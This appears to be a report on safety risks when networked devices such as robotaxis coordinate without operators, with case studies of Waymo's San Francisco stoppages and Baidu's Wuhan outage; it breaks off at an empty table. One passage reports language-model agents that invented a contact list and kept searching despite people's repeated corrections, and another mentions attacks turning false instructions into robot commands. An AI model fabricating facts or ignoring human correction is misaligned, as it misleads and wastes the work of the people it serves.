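# Safety and reliability risks when networked physical devices coordinate without human operators

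## What it means for devices to coordinate without an operator

Networked physical devices are machines that sense and change their surroundings and exchange data with one another. An ordinary house can have rooftop solar panels, a battery, a heat pump, a washing machine, a refrigerator and an electricity meter, all run together by a controller called a home energy management system. On a sunny afternoon, the controller starts the washing machine while the panels produce more than the house needs and stores the surplus in the battery. In the evening, when the price of electricity rises, it powers the house from the battery. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) places such a house at the lowest level of an automated power grid. One level up, an aggregator pools many houses into a "virtual power plant" and sells their combined flexibility to the grid.

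In a home with networked appliances, the residents choose a room temperature and an hour by which the laundry must be clean. The devices then switch on and off without anyone approving or watching each action. This is unsupervised operation, and robotaxis, warehouse robots and solar farms can work the same way. A washing machine that starts at the wrong hour is a minor problem in one house. But when the devices in a hundred thousand houses share a design, an operator or a network, they form a fleet, and the same error can put a sudden load on a regional grid.

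### The loop inside one device

Each device repeats a short cycle. A sensor measures something, and a controller computes a command from the measurement. This computation is all that "deciding" means for a device. An actuator (a motor, valve or switch) then carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result to begin the next cycle.

The faster a device's cycle, the less it can rely on a network. A thermostat can wait minutes for an answer from a distant server, but a walking robot cannot. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GR00T N1, a control model for human-shaped robots. The part that interprets images and language runs 10 times a second, and the part that produces movement runs 120 times a second. The robot can plan over a slow link, but a late balance command can make it fall. A physical device also has no neutral "off" state.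 *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) notes that momentum, gravity and contact keep changing a robot's state after a fault.

A simple thermostat follows a fixed, written rule, such as "heat below 19 degrees, stop above 21", and anyone who reads the rule can work out the command for every temperature. A learned model is a decision procedure that engineers fit to data or that a training program finds by trial and error. A home energy manager might learn from a year of records when the residents usually come home, and warm the house beforehand.

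The learned version can do things that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, but it can err on inputs unlike those in its training data, such as a week when a child is ill and the family never leaves. Its limits are also hard to state in advance, because the conditions under which it works are not written down anywhere, so engineers test a sample of situations and infer the rest. Darius and colleagues add that a model which keeps learning after installation may later treat the same input differently, so passing a test in spring does not guarantee its behaviour in autumn. Fixed rules also fail in situations their designers did not foresee, but an engineer can usually find the gap by reading the rule. Many machines combine the two: a learned model generates movement commands, and a hand-written filter blocks any that would break a safety limit.

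### Three routes of coordination

Devices coordinate when they adjust to one another, which they can do through a central server, direct messages or a shared environment.

The home energy manager is a small example of central control, and a robotaxi company that assigns trips from its own computers is a large one. A central server can compare all the devices and settle conflicts among them, but if it fails, every device is affected at once.

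Direct messages between devices suit tasks that leave no time to go through an intermediary. Nguyen and colleagues describe two humanoid robots in a factory that lift a car's cockpit module together. They must agree on which side each will take and when to lift. If a message arrives late, one robot starts lifting before the other, and the force passes through the module and disturbs the other robot's balance.

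Devices can coordinate through their shared environment without sending any messages. A car that brakes leaves less road space for the car behind. A solar inverter, which connects panels to the grid, measures the local voltage and adjusts its output, and this changes the voltage that the neighbour's inverter measures. Darius and colleagues call this indirect interaction and give traffic lights as an everyday example. This route is the easiest to overlook because the devices may have different makers, different owners and no data link between them. Kotz and Peters (2017), in *Challenges to ensuring human safety throughout the life-cycle of Smart Environments*, expect several owners to be the common case. For example, a landlord owns the heating and a tenant brings in her own gadgets, and conflicts between the two sets can create physical risks.

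Real systems combine the routes. The two robots with the cockpit module exchange messages, but each can also infer some of its partner's planned movements from the forces in the module. The messages are still necessary because those forces don't show that the partner has met an obstacle.

### How closely a person is involved

Engineers often say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action before the device takes it, "on the loop" when a person watches the device act and can step in, and "out of the loop" when nobody does either.

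A supervisor's right to intervene is useful only if the supervisor has a chance to use it. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) uses the term intervention authority for who or what can modify, reject or replace an action, and asks designers to state whether the intervention is physically feasible. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in two seconds. A supervisor who needs those two seconds to understand a camera picture can stop the car only after it has hit an obstacle 20 metres ahead.

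One machine can also fall under several oversight arrangements at once. In recent systems for operating humanoid robots remotely, a person guides the robot's movements while an onboard learned model keeps it upright without human input. Some automated vehicles rely on remote assistance, in which people respond to the vehicle's requests for help but don't drive it. Such a vehicle waits for approval in a few situations and acts alone in the rest. Oversight is therefore better described for each action than for the machine as a whole.

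### Six kinds of failure

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many devices at once because they share a part, a model or a link. A defective software update is the clearest example. Learned models are a less visible source, because every copy of a model has the same blind spots. Separately built models also often make the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, the kind behind chatbots. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure comes from language models, not from models that control devices such as cars or heaters, but it is a reason not to treat a second learned model as an independent check on the first.

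In a cascade, failure spreads because each device's response pushes others past their limits. When an overloaded power line disconnects, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overload too. In 2025, automatic disconnections of solar plants and other equipment blacked out Spain and Portugal. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) reports the same pattern in networked drones, where one fault can spread through their communication until the whole group fails. Isolating the faulty drone helps if the others have capacity to spare. Unlike in a common-cause failure, the devices fail one after another, so there is some time, perhaps only seconds, to stop the spread.

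In a synchronised response, many devices act at the same moment because they follow the same signal or schedule. This requires no fault in any part of the system. For example, 100,000 heaters of 2 kilowatts each draw 40 megawatts when a fifth of them are running, but 200 megawatts if they all switch on when a cheap tariff begins.

A growing oscillation is a swing back and forth that gets larger, either over time or from one device to the next. Delay is a frequent cause. When shower water takes ten seconds to respond, for example, the bather turns the tap too far, then too far back. If each device in a line multiplies a disturbance by a factor *g* as it passes it on, the disturbance after *n* devices is *g*ⁿ times its original size. With *g* = 1.1 it is almost seven times as large after twenty devices, and with *g* = 0.9 it has shrunk to about an eighth. Engineers call a line of vehicles string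 stable when disturbances shrink as they travel down it.

Devices can overload their human fallback by requesting more help than people can give. Suppose ten remote assistants each answer one request a minute, which is more than enough on a normal day. If a power cut causes a thousand vehicles to send requests at once, the last one waits 100 minutes. In San Francisco in 2025, robotaxis stopped in the street while waiting for human confirmation.

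Overload can also go unnoticed. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who get so many requests that they approve them by reflex, and Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Wong and Seet in which supervising more robots raised workload and could reduce a supervisor's grasp of the situation. One remedy, Fleet-DAgger, sends people first to the robots that have failed, are uncertain or face high risk. It assumes that supervisors can switch between robots instantly and ignores network delay.

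Intrusion means that an outsider takes control of devices or corrupts the information they act on. Kotz and Peters point out that, with the internet, the intruder no longer needs to be nearby. The attack may also be indirect. *From bits to atoms* (2026) traces attacks in which a false instruction enters a cloud service, becomes a correctly formed command and makes a robot move. An intruder can deliberately cause any of the other failures at the worst moment.

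### Why reliable devices can form an unreliable group

Reliability figures for single devices are a poor guide to a group's reliability unless the devices fail independently. Suppose each of two backup units fails once in a thousand uses. If the failures are independent, the units fail together once in a million uses. If one in ten of each unit's failures comes from a part they share, they fail together about once in ten thousand uses, a hundred times as often, even though each unit is as reliable as before.

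Shared parts explain only some failures; others come from how devices interact. For example, if two robots meet in a narrow corridor and each has the rule "stop and give way to anything in your path", both obey and the corridor stays blocked. Darius and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Rushby for two ways in which safe components make an unsafe system: through an interaction nobody anticipated, or through unanticipated behaviour along a known connection. They also describe simulations by Altmann and colleagues with learned agents, programs that act toward a goal. Two agents that had to collect items and could not communicate chased each other around instead of dividing the area. In a second task, they blocked each other in a passage. Testing a single device cannot reveal hazards that are absent when an agent works alone, which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks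 for AI Agents* (2026) includes among multi-agent risks.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system together in a controlled setting, starting with few agents and injecting faults such as late replies and corrupted messages. This is practical for software but much harder for heaters spread over a region, because the grid is part of the system under test.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a complementary measure called a per-robot safety floor, which is the protection each robot keeps when the network is gone, such as onboard balance control and force limits. The floor is sound design, but it protects people from a single machine and does not keep the group working. If every vehicle in a fleet loses its link and safely stops, the fallback is itself a synchronised response that fills the streets with stationary cars.

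### How recent surveys classify the risks

Surveys of interacting AI mostly start from the agents' goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). It also lists seven underlying risk factors, three of which bear directly on physical devices: network effects, destabilising dynamics and security. Classifying failures by goals suits thermostats and inverters less well, because their failures seldom result from conflicting goals. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that incompetence or vulnerability sometimes matters more than objectives.

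Reid and colleagues group agents by who governs them: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or no common authority. This grouping also works well for a home with several owners. Darius and colleagues list 17 risks in seven categories, including herding, strong coupling between similar agents and the lack of system-level safety.

Surveys of embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, tend to be organised around the parts of a single machine. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers under five layers: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and the agentic system, which adds memory and tool use. Nguyen and colleagues come closest to covering coordinating devices. They name three risks that a network adds to a robot: staleness, when information is out of date on arrival; correlation, when several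 robots depend on the same communication process; and propagation, when errors or malicious behaviour spread from robot to robot.

Very little of this evidence comes from groups of physical machines. Darius and colleagues identified risks from two constructed scenarios and from published work, much of it on language models or simulated agents. Reid and colleagues cover only software agents built on language models and do not claim that their framework extends further. In one of their cases, four agents were organising an event in a shared digital workspace when one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, which the rest took as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. The case clearly shows an error spreading through a shared environment, but it harmed no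 one and its setting was very different from a road or a power grid.

The robotics evidence has a similar gap. Li and colleagues tabulate 29 attacks on machine vision. Only four entries list real-world data as the test material, and the rest list published image collections, simulators or pictures from the web. Nguyen and colleagues found that nobody had tested any of the communication methods they reviewed on a physical humanoid. Only two of the studies they reviewed report falls caused by communication delay, both in simulated robots. The longer record of physical devices failing together comes from power grids, heating controls and cruise control, where most of the equipment follows fixed rules.

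## San Francisco, 2025: robotaxis waiting for human confirmation

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stood at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's cars can request confirmation from a person that it is safe to cross, and the company later traced the problem to too many of them using this safeguard at once.

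Waymo's cars drive with learned models, but that evening they handled dark traffic lights according to rules set by the company's staff. A Waymo car treats a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers in California must. In some cases it also sends a confirmation request to remote assistance and stays where it is until someone answers. Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says the company introduced these confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was much smaller.

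Waymo's remote assistants don't monitor the cars continuously, and a car can accept or reject their advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They worked from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a specialised team in the United States could move a stopped car.

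### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

PG&E said the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, when some 130,000 customers had no power, Smart Cities Dive reported. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said it detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon. Between then and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent at least some time in the affected area. The company said it saw no notable problems at the signals for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, it began to return cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities.

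At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. At 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and tried to park its cars or return them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

City records show an earlier problem. When the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, a Waymo car was blocking traffic there, and firefighters had to move it so that other units could get through. The city's transport agency filed these records with the same commission, also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026).

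Two more cases occurred in the hour when the backlog formed. An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The agency did not report how the delay affected the patient. At 5:32 pm, firefighters went to a fire near Grant Avenue in Chinatown. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

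Mayor Daniel Lurie was by then texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire truck. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and its report appears in Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 8:24 pm Mawakana wrote that all the locations were clear and had been since before 7 pm. Her account fits poorly with the city's records, in which most reports of problem cars came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Even when a company stops new rides, cars already on the road still have to park or drive back through the same dark intersections.

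City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A Waymo car blocked public transport in seven of them, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

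The agency warned that these figures probably miss many incidents, because its staff keep records to run services, not to track robotaxis. It also had difficulty separating the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the great majority were unrelated to Waymo. The three cases involving fire crews and the ambulance are firmer evidence, because dispatch records give the time and place of each.

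### How many cars stopped

Waymo at first declined to tell regulators how many vehicles had stalled, calling the number a trade secret (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot continue without outside assistance.

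Robotaxis stalled over 1,500 times, an average of nearly two stops for each of the 829 cars in the area. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakenly reported this figure as the number of cars that stalled in its summary of a city hearing held on 2 March 2026. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco a matching count of just over 800 cars. Not every stop happened at a dark signal. Waymo noted that the total includes cars stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. Some of those stationary vehicles were other Waymo cars, so some of these stops are still attributable to Waymo.

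Sources also disagree about what the number 63 counts. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 63 cars stopped in intersections, while SFCTA reports that someone had to retrieve a car by hand 63 times. The regulatory filing supports SFCTA's version. Waymo reported that over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself, which leaves at most 63 retrievals. Some of the retrieved cars were already parked out of the way. It is still unknown how many cars blocked an intersection or for how long. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four.

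By contrast, Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which shows that they could usually get through a dark intersection. Waymo did not separate the crossings that a person had confirmed from the rest, so the figure does not show how often the cars could cross without human confirmation.

### A backlog of requests or a lost connection

According to some accounts, the mobile network was at fault. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when 5G service failed. Waymo blames the spike in requests, both in its filing and in its hearing testimony.

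A spike in requests is the better-supported explanation. Waymo described a queue of requests that had arrived and were waiting for an answer, and a request that never left the car could not have joined that queue. The timing also fits, because signals had been dark for hours before the backlog formed in the evening, as more cars met more dark signals. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from Waymo. Neither the company nor the city has published network records that would rule out local gaps in coverage, and some cars may have had both problems.

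In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also considered lost communications as an explanation, but labelled it speculation. He also proposed that the cars might have rejected every suggestion the assistants made, or that the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity. Such a system can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

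A rough calculation gives some support to his last suggestion. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly over eleven hours, there were about eleven a minute. Seventy assistants taking a minute per request could answer 70 a minute, more than enough even if every crossing needed one. So either the crossings were bunched very tightly, or answers took much longer than a minute, or far fewer than 70 people were free for San Francisco, or the requests were badly sorted. Waymo's filing doesn't include the figures needed to tell which.

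### How the queue fills

Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal after every three minutes of driving, and 70 assistants each need one minute per request. Whether the assistants can keep up depends on the share of encounters that prompt a request.

| Encounters that prompt a request | Cars standing still | Of these, waiting for a free assistant | Wait before an assistant is free |
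|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 26 | 0 | none |
| 30% | about 100 | 30 | about 26 seconds |
| 60% | about 450 | 380 | about 5½ minutes |
| 100% | about 590 | 520 | over 7 minutes |

If 10% of encounters prompt a request, each car sends one after every 30 minutes of driving. About 26 assistants are then busy at any moment, and no car has to queue. At about 29%, all 70 assistants are busy. Above that, they can still release only 70 cars a minute, so the number of moving cars settles at the level that produces 70 requests a minute. At 30%, 700 cars are moving and 100 are standing, 70 with an assistant and 30 in the queue. If every encounter prompts a request, only 210 cars can be moving. The other 590 stand still, and the 520 in the queue wait about 7.4 minutes each (520 ÷ 70).

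The queue stops growing at that point because a stationary car reaches no new signals. On a real street, the 520 waiting cars would block other traffic. If the 800 cars needed no help, they would cross about 267 intersections a minute. Instead they cross 70, however well each car can drive. Hiring more assistants shortens the queue, but 240 cars still wait with 140 assistants, and it takes 200 assistants to remove the queue.

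The example is simplified, because real requests arrive unevenly, some take longer than others, and the about 70 assistants serve Waymo's other cities too. The example also uses a much higher rate of encounters than the average in San Francisco that day.

On an ordinary day, a small team can serve a large fleet because the cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked truck in Phoenix or a confusing road sign in Los Angeles. If 26 assistants are busy on average and the requests are independent, the number busy will rarely exceed 40, so a team of 70 seems more than large enough. During a blackout, the requests are no longer independent. Hundreds of cars need help for the same reason within the same hour, and a team sized for ordinary days can't handle that many requests.

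Waymo's other backups came under strain at the same time. Its own facilities had power cuts on 20 December, and the first-responder hotline had a backlog at the same time as the assistants. Retrieval crews had to drive through congestion that the stopped cars had worsened. The delay in the data link matters little compared with the wait for a human assistant, which can last minutes. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

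### Where a car should wait

If a robotaxi must wait for an answer, the harm from the delay depends on where it waits. A minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue. Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, should set a minimum requirement for it, so that not just any stop qualifies.

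Smith connects this to the standard's levels of automation. At level 4, the system handles its own failures within the conditions it was designed for. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over. Smith places a car at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help, but arguably at level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. Waymo confirmed in its filing that some cars stayed at intersections until an assistant answered. A human driver at a dark signal normally crosses when their turn comes, though it is harder to say what one would have done on streets that were already jammed.

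Several companies told Senator Edward Markey's staff that their cars are often designed to stop safely, typically by pulling off the road, if they cannot reach a remote assistant in time, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Pulling over requires room, which a car at the head of a line at an intersection may not have.

Smith also noticed in the pictures from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants may have to free them in a particular order. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering A first doesn't help, and assistants who take requests in order of arrival will sometimes do that. Smith doubts that operators can manage this if they treat each vehicle as independent. Someone, or some program, has to look at the whole street.

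### More human help or less

Missy Cummings, an engineer who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and formerly advised the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. According to Cyprus Mail, both proposed extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. The example above supports tying the rules to fleet size, because the same 70 assistants could answer every request without a queue if there were 200 cars instead of 800.

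By contrast, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that regulators had set the city up for failure by requiring one. The Chronicle reported his broader view that the cars could have resolved the jams themselves if there had been no human checks.

If a backlog caused most of the stops, his point about the connection is weaker, but his point about the checks still holds because the checks filled the queue. Human advice can also be wrong. Markey's staff cite a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

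The argument against Riggs is that the checks exist for moments when the car is unsure, so dropping them would reduce the risk of blocking the street but increase the risk of driving into crossing traffic. Comparing these risks requires knowing how often an assistant tells a car not to go, and how often the car would have gone without the check. Those figures are not public, and all seven companies that Markey's staff questioned refused to disclose even how often their assistants intervene.

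A Waymo representative told the hearing that the company's cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers. That figure covers only collisions, so it leaves out delays, such as a car holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A fleet that rarely needs help still needs enough staff to respond on a day when every car needs it, and a large reserve of staff is less useful if the cars request help with situations they could handle alone.

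### What Waymo changed

Waymo mostly sided with Riggs. It set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff notice a problem before the queue is long. It can now also mark a region as blacked out and notify every car there. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that in such an outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

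In the invented example, this remedy moves the fleet to a higher row of the table. If the share of encounters that prompt a request falls from 100% to 5%, about 13 assistants are busy and no car waits. The remedy takes little to implement and should work in a power cut, but only at dark signals and only after Waymo has recognised the outage and marked the right area.

Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and created a system for ranking problems by urgency, according to SFCTA. The company would not say when it would have more capacity to respond. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told the hearing that Waymo had not suspended service sooner because its protocol was to let riders reach their destinations. He accepted full responsibility for the communication failures. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the 53-minute call with the 30 seconds that a new California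 law allows.

### The fireworks of July 2026

The streets jammed again four months after the hearing, this time without a blackout. On 4 July 2026, large crowds came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in and around the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, unplanned road closures.

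The blackout update was not relevant in July, when the cars shared a different problem and many again stopped together. Koopman pointed out that a few dozen assistants cannot free a hundred cars at once, and that a car without a connection cannot get help at all. Many people in the area reported losing phone service, so a lost connection is a more plausible cause in July than it was in December, though Waymo has not confirmed it.

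Cars blocking other cars, a problem Smith had noticed in December, caused much of the disruption. At Lake and Arguello streets, a line of Waymos stopped behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, and traffic backed up into the Presidio. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that human drivers slowly realized the line was not going to move and overtook the cars one by one. Some cars ran out of battery and needed towing, and Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that stalled robotaxis then blocked the tow trucks. The failures cascaded, as each stopped car made the next stop more likely. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, had seen the pattern before and said that the other cars in a line "turn into paperweights" if the first one "doesn't know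 what to do".

Mayor Lurie, who had supported the company until then, asked the state for tougher standards. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes his letter, which said operators should "prove it before you deploy it". Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events in the city, including the Super Bowl and World Cup matches. That is fair evidence that crowds alone do not stop the fleet, but the fireworks also brought closed roads, possible gaps in phone coverage and hours of standing still on battery power.

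### The floods of November 2026

The storm of 18 November 2026 went better, mainly because fewer cars were out. Waymo followed the forecast for hours, reduced its fleet in advance and suspended service at about 11 am, but at least five cars stopped in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). One stopped at a flooded intersection with a passenger inside, and remote staff tried for half an hour before they could move it to the right-hand lane.

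In May, Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), the company issued a software update and then had to pause service in Atlanta, where another car had entered a flooded street. In San Francisco, the cars stopped at or in the water and blocked the road. Five stranded cars are far fewer than December's hundreds of stops, but the comparison is weak evidence about the software because the hazard was different and Waymo had withdrawn part of the fleet beforehand.

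Before the next storm, Waymo agreed on a pause with the city and suspended its whole service at 4 am on 23 November, with no date for its return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It had done much the same on 25 December 2025, five days after the blackout, when forecasters warned of flash floods. Contact with the city had clearly improved since the evening when the mayor had to text the company's chief executive about a fire truck.

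Withdrawing robotaxis before a forecast storm is a dependable safeguard, but it leaves riders without the service in bad weather. Withdrawal offers much less protection against an earthquake, a substation fire or a fault within the fleet, like the one that stopped robotaxis in Wuhan in 2026, because the cars are already on the road by the time anyone knows about the problem.

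## Wuhan and California, 2026: one fault repeated across a fleet

At about 9 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began to receive reports of robotaxis stopped in traffic. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, which ran hundreds of them in the city. More than 100 stopped, and police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Police reported no injuries.

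Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, while other vehicles passed on both sides. Several passengers were afraid to get out. Another passenger, whose car had stopped after a turn, read on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and left.

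### A lost connection and a rule to stop

The police did not say which system had malfunctioned. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) (roughly, "A hundred days since Apollo Go broke down in Wuhan"), a July commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that stopped each car where it was.

The commentary cites no investigation report or statement from Baidu, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It fits the timing, because cars on different roads are unlikely to all misread their surroundings on the same evening, but a faulty software update would fit just as well. In mid-July, 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* still described the police conclusion as provisional.

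If the cars did lose their connection, a fixed rule stopped them regardless of how well they could drive. The cars in Wuhan also could not have sent a request for help, whereas in San Francisco requests for confirmation reached the company and waited in a queue.

### Why a hundred stopped cars are more dangerous than one

Stopping is defensible when a single car loses contact with its operator. A stopped car can't hit anything, other drivers go around it, and one crew can collect it.

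Even one car stopping on an elevated road is dangerous. A driver at 80 kilometres an hour needs almost 70 metres to stop, made up of 33 metres to react, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, and about 35 metres to brake. The driver may have much less if a van ahead hides the stationary car until the van changes lanes. 凤凰网 reported several rear-end collisions that evening, which does not conflict with the police statement that nobody was hurt.

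When a hundred cars stop, the same danger exists in a hundred places. Drivers also lost a possible detour, because cars had stopped on both the second and the third ring road. Rescue takes longer too. If ten crews each need 20 minutes per car, a single stranded car is cleared in 20 minutes, but the last of a hundred is cleared after three hours and 20 minutes, or later if the crews get stuck in the jam. According to 凤凰网, at least one passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them.

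### China's response

China stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle licences in April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. Under the freeze, no company could enlarge its fleet, start a test project or enter a new city, whether or not it used Baidu's technology. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide could keep running their existing services.

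The freeze was over by 23 July, when San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was authorising robotaxis again. Reports from Wuhan differ. On 9 July, 凤凰网 reported that most of the city's Apollo Go cars were still parked under covers in remote car parks. Six days later, 김 wrote that Baidu was restoring the service in phases. Both can be true if Baidu restarted with only a few cars.

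China is also preparing a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems. On 16 June, its drafters completed the version that goes to the authorities for approval. According to 凤凰网's summary, if a car's connection is unstable or its remote assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff. The standard was still a draft when the commentary appeared in July, so it was not yet binding.

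Under such a rule, a car on a ring road might take the next exit and park. A hundred cars could still react to the same outage at once, but the rule could keep them out of the traffic lanes if they found room elsewhere. It also moves some of the risk from the connection to the onboard software. If every car uses the same procedure for coping alone, a mistake in that procedure could again make many cars fail together.

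### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 fails once per 1,000 hours on average, and each failure stops the car for one hour. Each car then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stopped in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 100 cars are stopped in the same hour is (1/1,000)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Even five cars would be stopped together only about once in 1,600 years of continuous operation.

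Now suppose that 1% of each car's failures come from a cause that hits every car, such as a failed server. Each car still fails once per 1,000 hours, so its record doesn't change. But the whole fleet stops at a rate of 0.01 × 1/1,000 per hour, or about once every 11 years. If ten companies had such fleets, one of the fleets would stop about every 14 months.

Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause β (beta). If each car fails at a rate λ, the whole fleet stops at a rate of β × λ. This rate does not depend on the number of cars, so a fleet of 10,000 stops as often as a fleet of 100 but leaves a hundred times as many cars in the road.

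Making each car more reliable does not make fleet-wide stops rarer unless the shared part improves too. If better sensors and brakes remove nine-tenths of the independent failures, each car fails only about once in 9,200 hours, but the whole fleet still stops once in 100,000 hours.

Road testing is also slow to reveal a shared cause of this kind. If 100 cars drive for 1,000 hours each, they accumulate 100,000 car-hours and about 100 failures. But the server has run for only 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has failed even once is about 1%, and adding test cars does not raise that chance.

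The 1% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that the shared cause occurs at a particular moment. Other shared causes depend on the situations a car encounters on the road. A larger fleet encounters more situations, so these faults appear sooner, but until someone corrects the fault, every car that encounters the same situation is likely to make the same mistake.

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

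Waymo opened freeway rides in its robotaxis to the public in November 2025. By April 2026, the cars, which use learned models to drive, were entering freeway lanes that construction crews had closed.

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update that doesn't require returning the cars to a workshop. The table lists the incidents Waymo reported to NHTSA and the measures that followed.

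| Date in 2026 | Incidents in closed freeway lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
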